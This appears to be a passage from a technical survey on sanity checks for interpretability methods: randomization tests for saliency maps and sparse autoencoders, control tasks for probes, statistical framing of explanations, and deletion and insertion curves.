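The computer scientist David Bau argued in 2025 that researchers should follow their curiosity, because nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. One supporting example is a 2021 paper that described some layers of a language model as a memory that stores facts under keys. It recommended no action, but it helped inspire later methods for editing facts in a model. Orgad and colleagues accept Bau's point and don't ask every project for immediate results, but they want researchers to keep track of what their findings make possible.

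AI Frontiers, by contrast, describes the practical returns on more than a decade of interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent" and recommends spending less on mechanistic work. Its theoretical argument is that a model's abilities take up terabytes of weights, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. It prefers methods that start from high-level properties such as honesty.

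The claim about returns is too strong. Lee and colleagues note, for example, that experts significantly improved a concept bottleneck model's assessments of knee arthritis from X-rays by correcting it. High-level methods do not have a clearly better record either. Linear artificial tomography, an early method of the kind the commentary recommends, scored 0.127 for steering on AxBench, below SAEs at 0.165, although the difference in means scored above both. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, but it applies to explanations of a whole model. An investigator checking whether a model has one particular hidden objective may need to explain much less.

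Bau's argument justifies funding research whose uses nobody can foresee, but not relying on that research to declare a model safe, a practical claim that audits can test. Basic research may also prove useful for something other than safety. Orgad and colleagues credit the discovery of the circuit that continues repeated text with influencing the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. They count this as a success, but some safety researchers worry about interpretability findings that make AI more capable.

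## Randomization tests for saliency maps

Researchers can reject some explanation methods without running time-consuming experiments with users. If a heat map looks the same whatever a network has learned, it can't help anyone find out what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues based two tests on this point in 2018. In one they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, and in the other they trained the network on shuffled labels. Each time they checked how much the maps changed.

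Randomization tests come from statistics. To test whether a drug works, a statistician can shuffle the record of who took it and recompute the difference between the groups. If shuffled records give differences as large as the real one, the real difference is not evidence that the drug works. Similarly, if a random network gives much the same saliency map as a trained one, the map is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

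### Gradient maps and guided backpropagation

A gradient map, the kind of saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), colours each pixel by the gradient of the score for one class. Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output through the layers. Write R for the gradient that arrives at a neuron from the layers above, and a for the neuron's activation. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant, differs from the ordinary gradient only in what each neuron passes down:

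- *Gradient*: R if a > 0, otherwise 0.
- *Guided backpropagation*: R if a > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0.

Suppose an applicant to the two-neuron lender has an income of 4 and three late payments, which leaves neuron A off and neuron B on. The score is 3A − 2B, so the gradient reaching B is −2. Multiplying it by B's weights gives 2 for income and −6 for late payments. Guided backpropagation discards the −2 because it is negative and returns 0 for both inputs, even though the late payments are why the lender turns this applicant down. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts this inability to show negative influences as a clear drawback.

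The appeal of guided backpropagation is visual. Gradient maps of photographs are noisy, while guided backpropagation draws crisp outlines of objects.

### A linear example

Suppose a model computes f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from the brightness of an image's two pixels, x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1. Training set the weights to 2 and −1, and a researcher then replaces them with −1 and 2.

| | Trained weights (2, −1) | Random weights (−1, 2) |
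|---|---|---|
| Output | 9 | −3 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) |
| Gradient × input | (10, −1) | (−5, 2) |
| Edge detector (difference in brightness) | 4 | 4 |

The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so it changes when they change. The edge detector doesn't use the model, so it gives 4 both times. Adebayo and colleagues found that edge detectors produce pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

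Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. Both pixels' scores change sign between the columns, but the first pixel's score is larger in magnitude in both, because that pixel is five times as bright as the second. A heat map that ignored the signs would highlight the same pixel for both models.

Integrated gradients, another widely used method, has the same property. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image x̄, often plain black, to the real image x, and multiplies by the difference between them:

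(x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

For a linear model with a black baseline, this equals gradient × input.

### The parameter test and the data test

Adebayo and colleagues ran the parameter test in two ways. In the *cascading* version, they randomized the layer nearest the output, then the next one too, and so on down to the input. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs. In the *layer-by-layer* version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others intact, to find out which layers a map depended on. They also tested small networks that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing.

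They compared the maps before and after with four measures:

- The rank correlation between the two maps' pixel scores, with their signs.
- The same correlation after removing the signs.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch.
- The correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps.

To check that a high value would be meaningful, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

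The data test compares the saliency maps of a network trained on the true labels with those of a new network trained on shuffled labels. The second network trained until it matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorising them, and it did no better than chance on new images. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, they couldn't have been about the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

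| Method | How it scores pixels | Parameter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gradient of the class score | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Adds up the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values removed at each layer | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Gradient × input and integrated gradients | Multiply a gradient by the image | Looked similar, but the signed correlation fell to zero |

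The guided backpropagation maps barely changed even when every layer was random. In a network that estimates age from X-rays of hands, the maps from trained and random weights were almost indistinguishable. In the data test, the maps changed but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily have taken them for sensible explanations.

### The dispute over integrated gradients

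The mixed result for integrated gradients followed a dispute over an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), in which Adebayo and colleagues reported that random and trained networks produced visually and numerically similar explanations. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* that the numerical similarity came from two choices in the analysis.

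Dropping the signs of the scores raised the rank correlation, which fell to zero when the signs were kept. Including pixels whose scores could never change also raised it. Integrated gradients always gives a score of zero to a pixel that matches the baseline, and nearly 80% of a typical digit image is as black as the baseline. Sundararajan and Taly calculated that two random maps have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half of their pixels. When they left out the black pixels but still ignored the signs, the correlation fell to about 0.4. The remaining correlation came from multiplying by the image, since multiplying images by purely random numbers gave 0.42.

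*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* reports results with and without the signs of the attribution scores. Sundararajan and Taly were right about the scores, but they conceded that people look at the pictures and that visualisation needed more work. The outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The signed scores contain information about the model that an unsigned heat map doesn't show.

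Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, confirmed the role of multiplication by the input. Without it, integrated-gradients maps of a photograph looked random from the third randomized layer on. On text, the method was sensitive to randomization with or without the multiplication, because each word's score is a sum over many internal dimensions whose positive and negative values largely cancel, leaving little of the input's structure. They recommend that users compare their maps with and without the multiplication.

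### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation on a simple random network approximately reproduces the input image. Each filter in such a network is a random pattern that activates only if it partly matches the image patch it is applied to. Guided backpropagation removes negative gradients, so it only adds the active filters together. What the filters share with the patch accumulates and the rest averages out, leaving a copy of the patch. The ordinary gradient adds some filters and subtracts others at random, which leaves noise. About a thousand small colour filters are enough for a good copy.

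None of this depends on the class the researcher chooses. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave almost the same map for every class in a trained network too.

Other methods fail for a different reason. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) studied eight methods that replace the gradient with their own rules, including several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). All except DeepLIFT gave maps that didn't depend on the weights of the later layers. Several of these methods multiply together matrices with no negative entries, one for each layer. A long product of such matrices sends almost every starting vector in the same direction, so the map hardly depends on the starting vector at the output layer. With one version of LRP, the explanations for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were nearly identical.

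Sixt and colleagues concluded that a method can't explain a prediction faithfully if it ignores the last layer. This is hard to dispute, because the last layer turns the network's features into a score for each class.

### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the test results depend on the network's task. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct saliency map for a trained network should highlight it. The map for a random network may highlight it too, because even random filters respond more to strokes than to blank space. The two maps can therefore look alike even when the method works. Photographs with one centred object have a similar problem.

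In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researcher tests it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks on which a trained network should attend to something different from an untrained one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits. One network learned to name the added shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
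- They put two small photographs side by side, one from a group of five classes such as espresso and banana, and one from a second group such as baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class from the first group, and the network reached about 77% accuracy.

On all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and untrained networks. When the image contained an espresso and a baboon, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso. The ordinary gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in these tests to prefer it to guided backpropagation.

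This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But the evidence consists of example maps that readers have to judge by eye, a practice Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. The comparison is also between whole networks, so it doesn't answer Sixt and colleagues' point about the last layer. Guided backpropagation may reflect what a network has learned to detect and still fail to explain why the network chose one class over another.

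### Noise, large activations and occlusion

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from conflicting test results for guided backpropagation and LRP. Both methods do badly when researchers randomize the model, but they clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients in an occlusion test, which blurs the regions a method scores highest and measures how far the prediction falls. Binder and colleagues found two problems with the randomization test that help explain the conflict.

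One is that noise gets the best score. For two maps A and B, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If the covariance isn't negative, the factor is smallest when the covariance is zero, as it is when one map is random noise. Binder and colleagues proved similar results for rank correlation and for squared error. A program that ignored the network and printed random dots would therefore look maximally sensitive to the network's weights. Gradients in deep networks are known to resemble noise, so part of their good score may come from this.

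The other problem is that randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't make the output depend on it, so an accurate map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomization. Strongly active neurons also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights connect both to a neuron above. By Binder and colleagues' formula, if the strong group raises that neuron's input, the chance that the weak group raises it by more is about 3%.

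Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one such layer in ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the originals. A faithful explanation should therefore have changed only partly, as the model had.

These arguments are strong against tests that randomize only some layers. They don't account for the result for a fully random network, which has no learned lower layers to keep the map similar. Nie and colleagues' proof explains that result better.

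Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, also doubt that large activations are the cause. They computed one map from only the strongest 10% of a layer's active neurons and another from only the weakest 10%. In the higher layers, the two maps were the same. On their account, methods such as guided backpropagation reproduce the parts of the image that activate many neurons. Randomizing the weights doesn't disturb this process, but deleting most of the weights in the top layers does, and deletion changed the maps much more than randomization did. Blurring the parts that activate many neurons also tends to change the prediction, which would explain the good occlusion results.

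### What the tests can rule out

Adebayo and colleagues proposed their tests to reject methods for particular tasks. Every method is insensitive to some changes in the model or the data, which makes it unsuitable for tasks that depend on those changes. Guided backpropagation is a poor choice for finding out why a network predicted one class rather than another, but it may still be useful for other questions. Zheng and colleagues argue that it shows what information survives to the higher layers. In their maps of a photographed bird, the bird's outline remained but the leaves and branches behind it disappeared.

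Passing a randomization test proves much less than failing one. Random dots pass, and developers can alter a method so that it passes. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, computed gradient × input for every class and kept a pixel only if the chosen class gave it a more extreme score than all the others did. In a random network with k classes, the chosen class has the most extreme score at only about one pixel in k, so the map is almost blank. On trained networks, the maps looked about as good as before. The change may well be an improvement, but passing the test doesn't establish that, because the rule would blank out a random network's map even if it kept the wrong pixels on a trained one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls the checks necessary but not sufficient.

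Binder and colleagues accept the tests as a yes-or-no check on whether randomization has any effect, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass. Even a yes-or-no answer can depend on the measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, maps of one kind from before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure. But their rank correlation was negative, and the overlap between their top tenths of patches was 0.109, about what chance would give. The cosine similarity was high because smooth maps without negative values resemble each other anyway. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism.

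Researchers still use the parameter test, and it can be informative if they pay attention to which layers they have randomized. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, applied the cascading version to a classifier of apple leaves:

| Layers randomized | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next blocks down | 0.29 | 0.32 |
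| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. *FedXCrop* concludes that low-level image structure, independent of what the classifier learned, determines much of the SmoothGrad map. The correlations support a narrower conclusion, because a map that depended only on the image would have stayed similar throughout the randomization, and this one changed as soon as the middle layers were randomized. The map seems to depend on the features the network learned but hardly at all on how the last layers used them, which makes it a weak guide to why the network chose a particular disease. *FedXCrop* sensibly advises caution about SmoothGrad's higher score for locating lesions.

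SmoothGrad changed substantially in the data randomization test in 2018, but a good result on one network and test doesn't guarantee a good one elsewhere. Integrated gradients has a poor reputation from image classifiers, yet it did fairly well under randomization in *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of weather-forecasting networks. Researchers therefore need to repeat the test for each new kind of model and each new kind of explanation, including sparse autoencoders.

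## Randomization tests for sparse autoencoders and probes

By 2019, researchers who studied language models had their own version of the randomization test, which they used on probes. A probe may succeed because the activations represent the property it predicts, or because the probe itself has learned the task.

### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each probe a second task that it could learn only by memorising. In their main example, the real task was to label every word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. "Run" might always count as an adjective, for instance. Grammar is no help with such labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its label. Their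 measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe could learn almost any labelling of words, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

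Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two main layers with an untrained network that received the same word vectors. These are the linear probe's results:

| Source of the activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe was barely more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained network. But memorising was much harder from the second layer, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words and more on something ELMo had learned.

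A weakness of selectivity is that it attributes success on the control task to the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.5% accuracy on random labels, 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. It was the least selective probe in the study, although another test had indicated the opposite. The control task is easier when activations make words easy to identify, so low selectivity may reflect the network as well as the probe.

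*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. The message must also convey the probe, so a probe that memorises thousands of labels scores badly. This method avoids the search that Hewitt and Liang needed to find settings that made their larger probes selective.

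Control tasks are still in use, and Barez and colleagues' 2026 survey has a subsection on them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control.

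### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) also made an early comparison with a random network in *Towards Monosemanticity*, because they worried that their SAE's latents might reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model had learned. They shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix of a one-layer transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, and trained an SAE on the resulting network's activations. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others, which the researchers couldn't make sense of, responded to seemingly arbitrary bits of code or LaTeX. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

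Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made the comparison on much larger models and got a different result. They cite the 2018 saliency test as the precedent. Their models came from the Pythia family and had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each:

| Version | Weights | Input |
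|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Normal |
| Fully randomized | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Normal |
| Randomized except embeddings | As above, but with the trained tables that turn tokens into vectors and back | Normal |
| Step 0 | The model's weights before any training | Normal |
| Noise control | Trained | A new random vector for every token, even when a word repeats |

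A language model then wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing. Scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while scores for the noise control stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well.

The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low. This fits the earlier work from 2023, in which Heap and colleagues note that automated scores also separated trained from random one-layer transformers. The gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew, which is unfortunate because safety researchers most want to understand the large models.

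Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how many different tokens activated each latent. For the texts that activate a latent most, let pᵢ be the share of its total activation that falls on token i. The entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

A latent that responds only to "file" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise like this. The explanations of the random models' latents could therefore score well because an explanation such as "the word 'file'" is easy to write and check.

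High entropy isn't a good sign by itself, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy. A latent that responds to unrelated tokens would look abstract by this measure. Entropy is therefore useful only alongside a score that is low for the noise control. Heap and colleagues describe entropy as a preliminary measure.

Reproducibility might also distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs on a random GPT-2 also earned high detection scores, but their latents did not reappear when training started from a different random seed. Reproducibility should also be measured against a random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that when compute is limited, an SAE's reconstructions can seem to have stopped improving while its directions are within 1.5% of the similarity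 expected from random dictionaries.

### Known features and frozen baselines

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. They also ran an experiment without a language model so that they would know the right answer.

For this experiment they made artificial activations with 100 dimensions by adding together random directions, or features, from a list of 3,200. About 20 features were active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity, then counted a feature as recovered if some latent pointed in nearly the same direction. They also measured

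explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use SAEs to find rare, dangerous behaviour.

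When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the similar BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. TopK allows a fixed number of latents for each input, whereas BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. TopK's success shows that the features could be recovered, so the other designs didn't fail because the task was impossible. BatchTopK still explained about 67% of the variance, so good reconstruction doesn't imply that an SAE has found the right features.

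The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three deliberately weakened versions. An SAE has an *encoder*, which decides how active each latent is, and a *decoder*, which holds the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction.

- *Frozen Decoder* fixes every latent's direction at random. The encoder can still learn when to use each one.
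- *Soft-Frozen Decoder* lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder is free.
- *Frozen Encoder* fixes at random the pattern that each latent looks for. Training can adjust only how strong the match must be and what the latent adds to the reconstruction.

The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. The baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on causal editing, and the trained SAEs scored 0.72 on both. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best separates examples of a concept from other texts, then tests how well that latent classifies new texts. Causal editing swaps latent values between, for example, Paris and Tokyo. A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there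 as French.

These headline figures combine the best results of different baselines. The full results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B are less even:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

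The Frozen Decoder does well on probing but badly on editing. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The Frozen Decoder scored 0.554, which is not much higher. On the other two layers that Korznikov and colleagues tested, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so there was little room for any baseline to look worse.

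The Soft-Frozen Decoder comes closest to matching a trained SAE overall, but it is also the least random of the three. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, which training can point in any perpendicular direction. A latent can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random starting point has practically no chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature, but this doesn't rule out a partial match good enough to be useful.

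They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves a free component of about 0.31. The editing score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637. This is better evidence for their view that the scores depend little on learned directions, although the encoder could still learn.

"Match" is too strong a word for the overall results. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better than frozen ones in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, across three layers, two SAE designs and five kinds of frozen SAE. Each version had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons may have missed real differences. But the gaps in probing are small given how severely the frozen SAEs were constrained. Korznikov and colleagues point out that an SAE with tens of thousands of latents will have some that fit a concept by chance, and sparse probing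 selects those.

They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data and report the gap on each metric. This would make published scores much easier to interpret.

### Structure that survives randomization

Neither study claims that SAE latents are meaningless. If trained and random models get the same score, the score is not evidence for or against the trained model's latents being meaningful. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation rather than a verdict on SAEs.

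The latents an SAE finds in a random network may also reflect real structure in the input. Language is sparse, in that any given word or topic is absent from most texts, and a random network can preserve this sparsity. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the same few features active, so an SAE may still be able to find them. In experiments with artificial data and word vectors, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may also make their inputs sparser. They do not settle whether preserved or increased sparsity explains their main result.

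Chess models support this account. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that board games differ from language because a useful concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare. Another likely reason is that no single move in a game's record shows such an attack, so the network has to compute it. A random network can't compute a chess position, though it can pass on a word such as "file" from its input.

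Yona and Greenfeld objected that the choice of task in the saliency test can make trained and random networks look alike. This objection applies at least as strongly to text. Transformers add each layer's output to a running total, so information about the current token can reach the last layer even if every layer in between is random. Heap and colleagues trained their SAEs on this running total. Their experiments with artificial data partly address the objection, but a fuller answer would need language tasks where the relevant concept can't be identified from individual words.

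Binder and colleagues' objections are weaker here. Noise doesn't get high auto-interpretability scores, as the noise control confirms, and Heap and colleagues found similar scores for trained models and models with every layer randomized.

Heap and colleagues cite the original saliency test paper but none of these critics. Korznikov and colleagues echo that paper's title without citing it. Their frozen baselines also test something different, because the activations still come from a trained language model. A good score for a frozen SAE shows that the score doesn't require a fully trained SAE, but not whether it requires a trained language model.

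Testing how latents affect the model's output avoids some of these problems. Bricken and colleagues argued that an SAE is trained only on activations, so if a latent has a sensible effect on the model's predictions, that effect can't come from the text alone. One of their latents responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated it. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. A random network can't pass this test because it doesn't predict anything well. The editing results suggest that a partly frozen SAE on a trained model might pass it, so researchers need both kinds of comparison.

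### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns these separate checks into a general proposal. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had run a very large number of comparisons without correcting for how many would come out positive by chance.

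The proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate, like the measured effect of a drug, and to test it against explicit alternatives. Researchers apply the same method to the real network and to B randomized ones, then compute

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 randomized networks do at least as well, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tried this on linear probes with 100 randomized networks for each of three tasks:

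- *Sentiment.* Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, easily beat guessing at whether a film review was positive. None was significantly better than probes on randomized versions of BERT.
- *Parts of speech.* Only the middle layers beat the randomized networks.
- *Geography.* Probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation. After passing through random layers, this fell to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did significantly better.

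What a randomization test measures depends on what the trained model is compared with. In the geography test, the randomized networks kept their trained word vectors, so the test measured what the later layers added. Randomizing the word vectors too would have tested whether the whole model had learned any geography. Other options include shuffling the labels, randomizing one block of layers, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. The failed test for parts of speech doesn't mean that BERT's other layers lack grammatical information, because much of that information is already in the word vectors and survives passing through random layers.

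Passing the test is, in the proposal's own words, "a low bar". A probe can beat every random network and still detect something other than what its label claims. The proposal therefore asks researchers to state three things: which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how they measure its errors. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error,

L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q)]

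where q is a question drawn from the chosen set and D measures the error.

The two-neuron lender, which scores applicants by 3A − 2B, shows why the set of questions matters. Suppose someone explains its score as 3A, leaving out neuron B. This gives the correct score of 6 for Rosa, but it gives 0 for Karl, whose true score is −4. The average error is 0 if all the questions concern applicants like Rosa, and 2 if half concern applicants like Karl. Readers therefore can't judge a claim of "low error" without knowing which questions were used.

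The proposal exempts both exploratory research that aims to produce hypotheses and studies of whether people find explanations usable. It doesn't exempt tests of practical usefulness, because a spurious explanation can also score well on a benchmark with no random comparison.

The extra work takes little compute for probes. Twenty randomized networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and each needs only a new set of activations and a new probe. SAEs take much more compute because each randomized network needs a newly trained SAE, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Training 20 would take about 240 hours for a single layer and setting.

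## Removal tests for input attributions

A saliency map that changes completely when researchers randomize the network can still highlight the wrong pixels. To test whether it highlights the right ones, researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure how much the prediction changes. If the map ranks pixels correctly, removing the highest-scoring ones should change the prediction more than removing the same number of other pixels. The test also works on words or table columns, and it doesn't need human judges or a known right answer.

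In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) saw it as an advantage that removal tests need no human judges. Suppose a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them. A test that compares its heat map with a hand-drawn box around the car would penalise the map for correctly highlighting the road.

### Deletion and insertion curves

An early version of the test comes from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They ranked squares of 9 × 9 pixels by their heat-map scores and replaced them with random noise one at a time, starting with the highest. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and f is the classifier's score, their measure is

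AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]

averaged over many images. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a larger area is better. They replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of each image, and compared every method with a random order. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which they had helped to invent, did best on all three sets of photographs. On one set, gradient maps did worse than the random order. Samek and colleagues suggested that this was because the classifier had learned from a different collection of photographs.

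Petsiuk and colleagues turned the idea into two curves. The deletion curve takes four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the whole image and record the probability p₀ of the predicted class.
2. Set the highest-scoring pixels to zero and record the new probability, p₁.
3. Repeat with the next pixels in the ranking until the image is blank, after n steps.
4. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

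If straight lines join the points, the area is

(1/n) × Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ (pᵢ₋₁ + pᵢ)/2

Suppose that, over four steps, one map gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, for an area of 0.3. Another gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, for an area of 0.65. The first map is better because the pixels it ranked highest mattered more.

The insertion curve starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Here a larger area is better.

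In the same paper, Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed an explanation method called RISE. It runs the classifier on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and gives high scores to pixels that were visible when the classifier gave the class a high probability. On one standard classifier, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. Some advantage is unsurprising, since both RISE and the deletion test blank out pixels. But this similarity doesn't guarantee a good score, since a method that slid a blank window across the image had the worst deletion score of the four methods tested, 0.142.

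*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that the deletion curve rewards sharp maps, while the insertion curve rewards spread-out ones. It treats deletion as the better measure because the first altered images are still close to the real one. Some researchers remove only a small part of the image, as little as 3.6% of the pixels according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023). That paper also trains classifiers so that their explanations score well on both curves. Such training might produce models that are easier to explain, but a good score is weaker evidence of a faithful explanation when the model was trained to achieve it.

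### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

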